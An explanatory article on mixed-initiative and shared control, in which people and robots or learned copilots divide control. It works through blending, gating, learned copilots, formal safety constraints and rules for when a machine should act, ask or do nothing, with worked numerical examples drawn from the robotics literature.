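# Mixed-initiative control: how people and learning machines share the choice of actions

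## What is mixed-initiative control?

In mixed-initiative control, a human and a machine can each start, change or take over action on a shared task. Engineers use it when neither can do the job well alone. The person usually knows what should happen but has trouble producing the movements because of distance, delay or disability. The machine moves precisely but may be wrong about the goal. Most of the research comes from robotics, especially remote manipulation, surgery, driving and devices for people with motor impairments.

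A person using a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair wants the left of two cups on a table. Steering the arm there by hand is slow. In the experiments of *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), the arm's hand could move along three axes and rotate about three, but the joystick had only two axes, so participants pressed buttons to switch between five control modes, each covering part of the motion. In the home study behind *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), most participants could command only one or two degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement). A machine that worked out which cup the user wanted could spare them much of this effort.

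The machine can help in several ways. Under supervisory control, the user picks the left cup on a screen and the arm reaches for it and grasps it, while the user watches and can stop it. Under blended shared control, the user keeps pushing the stick, the machine infers the likely target from those pushes, and the motors receive a combination of both commands at every moment. Under traded control, the two take turns. The user drives the gripper close to the cup and presses a button, and the arm finishes alone. Mixed-initiative control also lets either the user or the machine change the arrangement during the task. The user can take over the stick during an automatic grasp, and the machine can halt the user's motion when the gripper is about to knock the right-hand cup off the table.

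Mixed initiative can overlap with supervising, blending and trading, because those terms describe how the work is divided, while mixed initiative describes who may change the division. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, built two versions of the same simulated rescue robot. In both, the operator could drive the robot by joystick, or click a point on a map and let it plan its own route. In the "human-initiative" version, only the operator could switch between these modes. In the mixed-initiative version, the software could also switch, after comparing the robot's progress with what an expert would have achieved.

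### Must the machine be able to seize control?

Jiang and Arkin make this two-sidedness part of the definition in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. They define mixed initiative as a strategy in which humans and robots opportunistically seize initiative from each other, or give it up, during a mission. An initiative can range from low-level motion to the choice of the mission's goals, and it is mixed "only when each member is authorized to intervene" and take control of it.

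Of the sixteen systems that Jiang and Arkin sort, eight fail this standard, although their designers had described them as mixed-initiative or in similar terms. In one, a rescue robot looked for victims while the operator drove, and neither could take over the other's job. In another, the planning software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, the user had to trigger every planning operation. A force-feedback joystick passes because the operator and the robot both push on the stick, and the resulting force determines where the robot goes. In most of the systems that pass, the operator and the robot share only one element of the mission, typically the robot's motion.

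The argument for the strict reading is that a machine that isn't allowed to interrupt cannot help an operator who is drowsy, panicking or about to hit something. The argument against it comes from assistive robotics. Participants in the home study always wanted to be in control, and were wary of what a fully autonomous robot might do when it failed. According to *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023), an assistive arm is meant to increase a person's self-determination, and a high degree of robot autonomy can work against that. But too little autonomy leads to high workload, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025). One architecture in Jiang and Arkin's survey lets the robot take over when body sensors indicate extreme stress, but gives the human priority in any conflict.

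Much recent work on learning from human corrections uses one-way override, in which the person can interrupt the robot but not the reverse. Jiang and Arkin would not count this as mixed-initiative control. The wider usage does, since it requires only that both parties can start or change action. Including one-way override makes sense because an override creates the same learning problems whether or not the machine can also interrupt the person.

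### From remote manipulators to learned policies

The field began with work in places that people could not reach and machines could not handle alone. According to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025), Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 for settings such as those with long signal delays. The operator would send a goal, and a routine at the remote site would carry it out. The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s during work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where a computer observed the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the motion to fit. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the same questions for underwater vehicles and their manipulators. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years after "shared control", with ROTEX, a German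 space-robot experiment in which the robot independently closed small sensor-driven loops, such as those for turning a shaft. Writers used the two terms interchangeably from early on, and Hagenow and colleagues still do.

The phrase "mixed initiative" has a separate origin. Jiang and Arkin trace it to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students; it entered the literature on human-robot teams only in 1997. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out twelve principles for ordinary software. His test case was LookOut, an email assistant that estimated from the text of an open message how likely the user was to want a calendar entry. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in the appointment, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks. Several of the principles deal with wrong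 guesses. The user should be able to start or dismiss the service easily, and when a guess is uncertain, the program should do less but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not identify a time for the meeting, it opened the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user.

Older robot systems mostly chose among goals a designer had listed in advance. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, replaced the list with a large language model that keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes. For example, once the user has grasped a sponge, "clean the plate" becomes a candidate. The user's joystick movements raise or lower the probability of each candidate, and the system blends in motion towards the most likely one. Twelve participants spent less time steering with this system than with earlier methods, though they still had to correct fine-grained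 mistakes in the generated skills.

### How the machine learns

Modern systems learn at least part of the machine's behaviour from data. Fu and colleagues' setup illustrates the basic terms. The state, $s$, is what the system measures about the situation, which here is a camera image, the arm's pose and the gripper's position. The action, $a$, is a velocity for the hand plus a command to open or close the gripper. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is often probabilistic, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

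Imitation learning fits the policy to demonstrations. People steer the arm to the cups many times, and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions they took. Nobody has to define success, but the demonstrations provide little information about how to act in situations they don't cover.

Reinforcement learning defines success through a reward, a number $r$ given after each action, such as 1 when the arm lifts the correct cup and 0 otherwise. The policy learns by trial and error to make the total reward large. This total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a successful lift counts for about 0.36 if it is 20 steps away and about 0.13 if it is 40 steps away. The value of a state is the expected total from that state onwards when following the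 policy.

A critic is a learned estimate of this total for an action in a given state, usually written $Q(s,a)$. The algorithm trains it on recorded steps, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For each step, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the policy would choose in $s'$. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Because the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

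Because robot time is scarce, many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. This works only for off-policy methods, which can learn from actions chosen by a person or by an older version of the machine's policy. On-policy methods learn from the current policy's own choices. Suppose the machine was moving its arm toward the cup on the right and the user pushed the joystick left. An on-policy method that records "left" as the machine's choice computes the wrong update. An off-policy method can use the step, although its critic may still badly misestimate the value of actions that neither the user nor the machine has tried.

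### Whose action reaches the motors?

Arbitration is the rule that turns the human's input and the machine's proposal into the executed action, the one that reaches the world. Gating is arbitration by switching: one party's action goes through and the other's does not. The executed policy is then a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid s) = g\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + (1-g)\,\pi_M(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that action $a$ reaches the motors in state $s$. The human's policy $\pi_H$ is the probability that the person would command that action, and $\pi_M$ is the same probability for the machine. The gate $g$ is the probability that the human has control, so it is 1 when the human has control and 0 when the machine does. The gate usually varies with the state, since people take over more often near the edge of the table than in the middle.

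The formula mixes probabilities, whereas blending combines the commands. If the user pushes left at full speed and the machine pushes right at full speed, an equal blend cancels the sideways motion and the gripper heads for the gap between the cups. If a gate with $g = 0.5$ instead picks one party for the whole reach, the gripper goes to each cup half the time.

The mixture is exact only if the gate $g$ depends on the state alone. If a person takes over because of the move the machine is about to make, $g$ must also depend on that proposed move. A success rate recorded while someone stands ready to intervene measures $\pi_{\text{exec}}$, so it can be high even if $\pi_M$ would knock over the cup when left alone.

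### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers in this field use the word "stable" to mean different things. A control engineer usually means that the physical loop does not oscillate. If a robot arm responds half a second late, the user sees nothing happen and pushes harder. The arm then overshoots, the user pulls back, and each swing can be larger than the last. Some of the methods that Hagenow and colleagues review filter the user's input to prevent this oscillation.

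Someone who trains policies calls training stable if further training does not make the policy worse. Training can be unstable in this sense even when every movement is smooth. For example, after a bad run of updates, a robot arm may reach for the wrong cup without shaking. Conversely, a policy that nobody is training any more can still be part of a control loop that oscillates.

When the user is learning too, "stable" can mean that the person's habits and the machine's policy stop changing in response to each other. This outcome is not necessarily good. For example, Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes coffee well and tea badly, and a user who ends up drinking more coffee.

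### What researchers build, and on whom they test it

Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading robotics venues for papers from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned shared control or shared autonomy. They found 405 and kept 195. A paper could count under several methods. The most common method was optimization (41 papers), which computes the command that best meets stated aims such as safety and closeness to the user's input. Next came input blending (32), compliance control (24), which regulates how far the robot yields to a push, and inference of the user's goal (22). Reinforcement learning appeared in 20 papers, eight of them from 2024. Traded control appeared in 12, imitation learning in 11 and large language models in three.

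So only a minority of the papers in this sample were about learning, though the sample probably understates learning's share of the research. The search found only papers that used one of the two phrases, so it would miss a paper that used neither, even if it was about learning from interventions.

The studies are small. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically meant no user evaluation or an informal one, such as a demonstration by the authors. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10. Small samples are sometimes justified, since surgeons, for example, are hard to recruit. But if ten people each try two systems, a standard statistical test has about a four-in-five chance of detecting an average difference as large as the spread in that difference from person to person. The test will mostly miss subtler effects, so "no significant difference"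 in such a study is weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

Most of the experiments also lasted less than an hour. Chiou and colleagues trained their 20 participants for 20 to 25 minutes, until each could finish an obstacle course without a collision, and then ran five identical trials. After about an hour and a quarter, their performance had still not levelled off. A shorter comparison may therefore partly measure which system newcomers learn faster.

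## How can a human's action and a machine's action be combined into one?

The simplest way to combine two commands is to average them. In linear blending, the executed action is

$$a_{\text{exec}} = w\,a_H + (1-w)\,a_M,$$

where $a_H$ is the person's command, $a_M$ is the machine's, and the weight $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. Designers have tried many ways of setting the weight. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, lists the smoothness of the motion, the operator's reliability and the machine's confidence in its planned path, and notes that wheelchair researchers in particular adopted the formula widely.

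With robot arms, the machine's weight usually increases with its confidence about the user's goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, call this approach "predict-then-blend". The machine predicts which object the user wants, plans a motion towards it, and blends that motion with the user's command. The version they tested, which follows earlier work by Dragan and Srinivasa, calculates confidence as $\max(0,\,1-d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest target and $D$ is a cut-off. If $D$ is 40 cm, the machine contributes nothing until the gripper comes within 40 cm of a cup, and at 10 cm its confidence is 0.75. The user therefore gets help only late in the movement, and passing close to a cup raises the machine's confidence even if the user is reaching for something else.

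### Two safe commands can average to a collision

Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The user steers left (−1) and the machine steers right (+1). Either command alone would miss the pillar. Averaging them with equal weights gives $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0$, so the wheelchair drives straight into it.

Adjusting the weight only partly helps. The blended command is $1 - 2w$, so if the wheelchair needs a steering command of at least 0.5 in either direction to clear the pillar, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. Below 0.25, the machine overrides a good choice by the user, and above 0.75, the user does most of the steering with little help. Confidence about the goal doesn't solve the problem either, because the machine can be certain that the user wants the door behind the pillar and still choose the opposite side from the user.

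Trautman argues that the mistake is to reduce each party to a single command before combining them. The alternative is to keep a probability for every path and choose the most probable pair:

$$p(h, r) \propto p_H(h)\;p_M(r)\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-r)^2}{2\lambda}\right).$$

Here $h$ is a path the operator might want and $r$ is a path the robot might take. The operator's past inputs determine $p_H$. The planner determines $p_M$, which is close to zero for unsafe paths. The last factor is larger when the two paths agree, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the robot follow the operator more closely. Suppose the planner gives 0.6 to passing on the right and 0.4 to passing on the left, the operator is clearly pushing left, and $\lambda = 1$. Passing on the right scores $0.6 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.08$, while passing on the left scores 0.4. The wheelchair goes left, which is safe and what the operator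 asked for.

Linear blending is a special case of this model. It is optimal if the operator wants exactly the current command and the machine's possible paths form a single bell curve. Trautman proved that if the operator's or the machine's distribution has more than one peak, linear blending is suboptimal in agreement, safety and efficiency, however one measures agreement.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because "optimal" means most probable under Trautman's own model. The result therefore matters only to the extent that the model is good and its probabilities are accurate. Trautman also concedes that averaging works when the two parties' best paths lie close together. It's safer to take the theorem as showing that linear blending has no general guarantee, rather than that it always does worse. The 2015 paper contains no experiments. A follow-up, *Generalized Shared Control versus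 Classical Shared Control* (2016), adds that it can be very hard to predict when a disastrous average will occur.

Simulations provide some evidence that the problem is real. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used a search algorithm to build a varied collection of difficult scenarios for a shared-control arm near obstacles. The search filled 69% of the possible categories for linear blending and 47% for the method that Javdani and colleagues proposed, and it found many collisions for linear blending. A search for failures can show that they exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one.

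### Helping before the goal is clear

A predict-then-blend system has to settle on one goal before it can help, and in a cluttered scene that may not be possible until the hand has almost reached its target. Javdani and colleagues' system instead keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the best expected value across all of them.

The probabilities come from the user's inputs. For each goal, the system has a model of how someone heading there would move the joystick, in which costly inputs are exponentially less likely than efficient ones. Bayes' rule then gives

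$$p(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \propto p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(u_i \mid x_i, g),$$

where $g$ is a goal, $u_i$ is the user's input at step $i$ and $x_i$ is the robot's state at that step. The product deliberately leaves out the robot's own motion. Otherwise, an arm that had started drifting towards the left cup would treat its own drift as evidence that the user wanted the left cup, and its confidence would feed on itself.

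The system then estimates how much time each goal would still take after each action, and picks the action with the lowest expected time. Suppose both cups stand ahead of the gripper, and the user wants the left one with probability 0.6. Moving forward leaves 8 seconds whichever cup the user wants. Moving left leaves 7 seconds if the user wants the left cup and 12 if not, so its expected time is $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 12 = 9$ seconds. Moving right leaves 12 seconds for the left cup and 7 for the right, so its expected time is 10 seconds. The arm therefore moves forward, making progress without knowing the goal. If the probability of the left cup rises to 0.9, the expected time for moving left falls to 7.5 seconds and the arm moves left.

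Finding the best plan under this kind of uncertainty is generally intractable. Hindsight optimization is a shortcut that calculates the costs as if the true goal will become clear after the next step. An arm controlled this way never moves just to find out what the user wants, but Javdani and colleagues think users would find such movements frustrating anyway. They also add a penalty for the squared difference between the executed action and the user's command.

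Ten people with experience in robotics used this method and predict-then-blend to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less, but they didn't like it more. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred predict-then-blend) to 7 (preferred the new method), though this was not significantly different from neutral. One participant complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own. Those who preferred the new method tended to let the arm move mostly by itself and nudge it towards the right object, while those who preferred predict-then-blend often pushed against it.

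Each person made only three recorded grasps per system, so some of the dislike may have come from unfamiliarity. Still, the study is a reason not to judge assistance by speed alone. The same approach works when the person and the robot act separately on a shared task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) report in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that users spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often than with predict-then-act methods.

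### Discarding only the bad actions

All this requires a list of goals, a cost function for each, and a model of the user. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) set out to do without them. They call the user the pilot and the assisting policy the copilot. The copilot learns a critic, $Q(s,a)$, by reinforcement learning. It discards the actions with low estimated values and executes whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's.

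To decide which actions are too low, they first subtract the value of the worst action, giving $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \min_{b}Q(s,b)$. An action survives if

$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\max_{b} Q'(s,b).$$

The tolerance $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the best action is allowed, to 1, where every action is allowed and the pilot has full control. In the pillar example, suppose the critic assigns 10 to turning right, 6 to turning left and −10 to going straight. After the subtraction, these values become 20, 16 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.6$ the threshold is 8, so both turns are allowed and the copilot carries out the pilot's left turn. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the threshold is 18, so the copilot turns right even though the pilot's left turn was safe.

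Under this formula, $\alpha$ does not set a fixed level of safety. If we add a fourth action, reversing off a ledge, with a value of −100, the other values, measured from this new minimum, become 110, 106 and 90. The threshold at $\alpha = 0.6$ is then 44, so driving into the pillar counts as acceptable. Reddy and colleagues chose the formula because rescaling all the values doesn't affect it. For their main human study, they set $\alpha$ to 0.6 by judgement, to suit the difficulty of the game and the average player's skill.

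The pilot's command is also an input to the critic's network, alongside the measured state. The critic can therefore learn that a pilot who keeps pushing left probably wants to land on the left, without being given a list of landing sites. Part of the reward is general, such as a penalty for tilting. The rest is a signal at the end of each attempt that indicates whether the pilot got what they wanted.

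Most of the tests used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot couldn't observe where the flags were, and working alone it landed correctly 2.6% of the time. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded 15% of the time alone and 28.7% with the copilot, while its crash rate fell from 75% to 18.6%. The copilot therefore helped mainly by preventing crashes. When Reddy and colleagues gave the copilot the possible goals and a roughly accurate model of this pilot, inferring the goal explicitly worked better than having the network interpret the raw commands.

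Twelve people then played an easier version of the game, 30 attempts with the copilot and 30 without. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with its help. The teams succeeded more often than the copilot flying alone, but they also crashed more often. Some players found the copilot inconsistent, or too aggressive in stabilizing the craft at the expense of its descent.

In another study, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with the camera pointing at a chosen object. They did much better with the copilot. But the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, which reduces the rule to gating. The human flew while pressing a key, and the copilot flew the rest of the time. So the drone result is only weak evidence about the value of discarding bad actions.

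Learning the critic can be difficult too. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) built its own version of this copilot for comparison, but this version failed to converge in randomly generated environments and had to be trained in the same environment used for the evaluation. The rule also needs a short list of discrete actions to compare. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) handles continuous commands by training a copilot to adjust the human's action as little as possible while satisfying constraints that don't depend on the goal. This copilot improved performance in Lunar Lander and in a simulated drone task.

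### Moving a command towards what experts do

Averaging can cause trouble during training as well as during control. In *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, Yoneda (2024) describes a simple network trained on expert drivers, some of whom dodge an obstacle on the left and some on the right. If training minimizes the squared error, the network averages the two and learns to drive into the obstacle. A diffusion model avoids this by learning to remove random noise from examples. It can then turn noise into new examples of either kind rather than something in between.

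Yoneda and colleagues use such a model as a copilot. They train it on expert demonstrations without telling it the goals. At each step, the copilot adds some noise to the user's command and then runs the denoising process, which yields an action more like the experts'. The noisy command has the form

$$\sqrt{k}\,a_H + \sqrt{1-k}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising continues.

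The amount of noise determines how much of the user's intent is kept. Suppose experts steer at either −1 or +1, and the user steers at −0.8. With $k = 0.9$, the noise has only about a 1% chance of making the command positive, so denoising will usually produce something near −1. With $k = 0.1$, the chance is about 40%, and the copilot will often turn the wrong way.

Yoneda's simulations show this. In one task, a user trying to reach the left of two goals succeeded in two of ten attempts without help. With moderate noise, the user reached the left goal in the vast majority of attempts. With noise near its maximum, the motion was expert, but the attempts split evenly between the two goals, so the user no longer had any influence over the destination.

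This approach is attractive because the copilot can be trained without a reward or a human partner. Training does require demonstrations that cover what the user might want, because the model cannot distinguish a mistake from a sensible command that is unlike anything in the data.

### Intervening only when every goal agrees

Some of the methods above use a fixed tolerance or amount of noise that somebody has to tune, and the right setting may change from one moment to the next. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed setting with a gate. IDA (Interventional Diffusion Assistance) uses a diffusion copilot like Yoneda's, but executes the copilot's action only when it is better than the user's for every possible goal. Otherwise, it executes the user's command unchanged.

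To make the comparison, IDA needs a critic $Q(s,a \mid g)$ from an expert policy that could see the goal $g$. The gate averages the sign of the difference over all goals:

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\operatorname{sign}\big(Q(s,a_C \mid g) - Q(s,a_H \mid g)\big),$$

where $a_C$ is the copilot's action and $|G|$ is the number of goals. It opens only when $A = 1$. If the user moves towards the left cup and the copilot proposes moving right, the copilot's action is better for one cup and worse for the other, so $A = 0$ and the user keeps control. If the user drives the gripper into the table, nearly any alternative is better for both cups, and the copilot steps in.

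McMahan and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the user is nearly optimal, the combined performance is at least as good as the user's, and if the user is about as bad as possible, it is at least as good as the copilot's. Neither guarantee covers users in between, who are presumably most of the people who'd want a copilot. Using an expert's critic is also a problem because it estimates what would happen if the expert took over after this action, when in reality a novice will still be flying. An approach that an expert could easily rescue may therefore pass the test when it shouldn't. And because the gate uses only the sign of the advantage, a tiny advantage is enough to override the user if it holds for every goal.

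The experiments are nonetheless encouraging. Eight people played Lunar Lander alone, with an always-active diffusion copilot, and with IDA, for 90 attempts each. They did not know which system they were using.

| | Correct landing | Crash | Landing in the wrong place | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
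| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The wrong landings and time-outs are what one would expect if constant help interfered with what the user was trying to do. IDA nearly eliminated both, and players rated it as easier and more controllable. But it more than doubled the crash rate compared with the always-active copilot. By my simple calculation, which counts wrong landings and time-outs as equally bad, the always-active copilot is better if a crash is more than about six times worse than either. That weighting would be strange for a video game but might be right for an expensive drone.

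Constant assistance did much worse in a second simulated task, steering a two-jointed arm to a target. An expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with the always-active copilot, perhaps because the copilot couldn't infer such precise goals from the pilot's movements. With IDA, the expert still hit 18.8, and an error-prone pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3. When IDA used made-up goals instead of the real ones, the error-prone pilot still reached 2.9, though the expert fell to 18.0.

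Jonathan Kao, one of IDA's designers, also worked on copilots for people who control devices with brain signals. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, from 2025, Kao and colleagues decoded movement commands from electrodes on the scalp. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the unassisted rate and could use a robot arm to move blocks, which had been impossible without one. This is a large effect on a task that matters, but it comes from only one participant with paralysis. Scalp signals are also noisy, so a copilot has far more room to improve control than it would with a working joystick.

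### Limits that no command can cross

None of the learned copilots can promise that the robot will stay out of a particular room. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, designed a controller for mobile robots that can, under certain assumptions. The executed velocity is

$$u = u_R + \kappa\,u_H,$$

where $u_R$ is the robot's own navigation command, $u_H$ is the operator's command, and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Unlike in linear blending, the robot's command always counts in full. Only the operator's influence changes, and it shrinks as the robot gets close to a forbidden state:

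$$\kappa = \frac{\rho(d-d_s)}{\rho(d-d_s)+\rho(\varepsilon+d_s-d)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest forbidden region, $d_s$ is a safety distance and $\varepsilon$ is the buffer width. The function $\rho(z)$ is $e^{-1/z}$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise, which makes the transition smooth. With a safety distance of 0.5 m and a buffer of 1 m, the operator has full influence at 1.5 m, half at 1 m, about 6.5% at 0.75 m, and none at 0.5 m.

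A state can be forbidden even if it contains no obstacle. The operator writes the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid room 5" or "keep returning to the charging station". Some requirements are hard and others soft. Software combines the hard requirements with a map and searches for states from which no route could satisfy them. An empty corridor that the robot could enter but never leave might be forbidden for this reason.

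At the boundary of a forbidden region $\kappa$ is 0, so only the robot's command has any effect. If that command points directly away from the region, the robot can't cross the boundary, whatever the operator does. This safety proof assumes that the map is right and that the robot immediately moves at the commanded velocity. A heavy robot, or one with a delayed controller, could still cross the boundary.

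The proof also covers only what the robot must never do, not what it must do. In open space $\kappa$ is 1, so an operator who kept pushing against the robot with equal force could hold it still forever and keep it from getting back to its charging station. Avoiding dead ends doesn't by itself ensure progress, although Guo and colleagues claim that their system satisfies hard requirements of both kinds for all human inputs.

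In a simulated office, an operator drove a robot through a corridor that it was supposed to avoid if possible. The controller allowed this and afterwards gave that soft requirement less weight. Later in the same run, the operator spent 100 seconds driving the robot towards a forbidden room. The operator's influence fell to almost nothing, and the robot carried on with its plan.

### What each method needs, and when it overrides the user

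| Method | What the designer supplies | When the user's command gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Linear blending | A planner and a rule for the weight | Whenever the commands differ, in proportion to the machine's weight |
| Trautman | Probabilities for both parties' paths | When another path scores better on safety, efficiency and agreement together |
| Javdani and colleagues | Goals, their costs and a model of the user | When the expected saving exceeds the penalty for departing from the command |
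| Reddy and colleagues | A reward, a success signal and a tolerance | When the critic's estimate falls below the threshold |
| Yoneda | Expert demonstrations and an amount of noise | At every step, by an amount that grows with the noise |
| McMahan and colleagues | An expert critic, possible goals and a copilot | When the copilot's action is better for every goal |
| Guo and colleagues | A map, formal requirements and a safe navigation controller | As the robot approaches a forbidden state |

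Dropping one kind of prior knowledge usually means relying on another. Reddy's copilot needs no list of goals, but it needs many practice attempts and someone to judge them. Yoneda's needs no reward, but it depends on the experts having had similar goals to the user's. IDA doesn't have to guess the user's goal, but the quality of its test depends on its set of possible goals. If the user wants to hover for a while and the set contains only landing sites, descending can look better than hovering for every goal in the set.

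It's hard to say in general when help should override intent, because a critic or a set of demonstrations can't distinguish an error from a wish that the designer didn't anticipate. With Guo's division into hard and soft requirements, someone at least has to decide beforehand which wishes the robot won't carry out. But someone also has to be able to write the requirements down, which is feasible for "stay out of room 5" and much less so for "don't spill the tea".

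### Blending with a general-purpose robot model

Most of these copilots work for only one game or task. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, could serve as a copilot for many tasks without new training. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a VLA's actions with a person's live commands without changing the model. The researchers compared three arbitration strategies in simulation and on a real robot, in a study with 14 participants.

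On the real robot, the combination succeeded up to 77.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the VLA alone and 34.5% for people alone. If the conditions were comparable, choosing the better of the two for each attempt would have succeeded at most 42.8% of the time, the sum of their separate rates, so the combination must often have succeeded where both would have failed separately. People had to intervene 45% of the time, and their scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell by 28.2%. Developers can use sessions like these to collect training data.

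The VLA performed poorly here because such models are brittle in situations unlike their training data. A stronger one would need less help, but the user would find it harder to overrule through averaging alone. If it confidently reached around the right side of an obstacle while the user steered left, an equal-weight blend would still send the arm into the obstacle.

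## Who should decide when control changes hands?

Gating, unlike blending, requires someone to decide when control changes hands. A designer can leave that decision to the human, the machine or both. Jiang and Odom (2018) describe the aim in *Toward Initiative-Decision Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* as having the best-suited team member do the work. This is hard because neither party knows everything relevant. For example, a robot arm's user knows which cup they want but may not know that the arm has never practised on a cup of that shape.

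*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls switching "human-gated" if the person decides when to intervene and "robot-gated" if the robot does. Human-gated switching requires the person to watch constantly, which is tiring with one robot and impractical with a fleet. With robot-gated switching, the person can do other work until the robot asks for help, but nobody corrects a failure that the robot doesn't detect. With two-way switching, the person and the robot can each cover for the other's lapses, but they can also compete for control.

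Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, explain how a two-way switcher for rescue robots can work. A route planner with an idealized map calculates how fast the robot should be approaching its goal. The software compares this with the robot's actual speed and smooths the difference, $e_t$, over time:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}.$$

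Control passes to the other party when $E_t$ reaches about 0.07 metres per second, unless the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is then probably already recovering from a problem. The researchers chose these numbers by replaying earlier trials in which only the operator could switch control. They looked for settings that reproduced the operators' timing, and penalised every switch more than five seconds away from one the operator had made.

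The smoothing prevents false alarms but causes delay. The largest possible difference in this system is 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that was keeping pace suddenly stops, the smoothed error takes 20 updates to reach the threshold.

In simulation, two-way switching improved navigation compared with human-only switching. Operators also had a lower workload and did better on a second task, judging whether pictures showed the same object from different angles. But the experiment favoured two-way switching, because sensor noise impaired the autopilot in one part of the course and the picture task distracted the operator in another, so one of the two was always better placed to drive. If dust blocks the laser scanner while the operator is busy, handing over control may not help.

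### Act, ask or do nothing

Chiou and colleagues copied their threshold from human behaviour. Horvitz instead derives one from the costs and benefits of helping. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants a particular action. The expected utility of acting is

$$p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

and the same formula with different utilities applies to doing nothing. Acting is better when $p$ exceeds

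$$p^* = \frac{C}{B+C},$$

where $B$ is what acting gains over doing nothing if the user wants the action, and $C$ is what it loses if they don't. If a wrong action costs twice what a right one gains, the machine should be more than two-thirds sure before it acts.

The machine can also ask. This is usually less good than performing a wanted action straight away, but much better than performing an unwanted one. Suppose a robot arm could finish a grasp automatically, with these utilities:

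| | User wants it | User doesn't want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −2 | $3p - 2$ |
| Ask | 0.6 | −0.2 | $0.8p - 0.2$ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when $0.8p > 0.2$, or $p > 0.25$. Acting is better than asking when $2.2p > 1.8$, or $p$ is above about 0.82. At $p = 0.7$, acting is worth 0.1, which is better than doing nothing, but asking is worth 0.36.

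The thresholds should depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, the penalty for an unwanted question might be 0.6 rather than 0.2. Asking is then worthwhile only above 0.5, while the threshold for acting without asking falls slightly, to about 0.78. So when questions are more annoying, the machine should sometimes do nothing and sometimes act in cases where it would otherwise have asked. If the user is in a hurry, the penalty for failing to help is larger, which lowers the threshold for acting.

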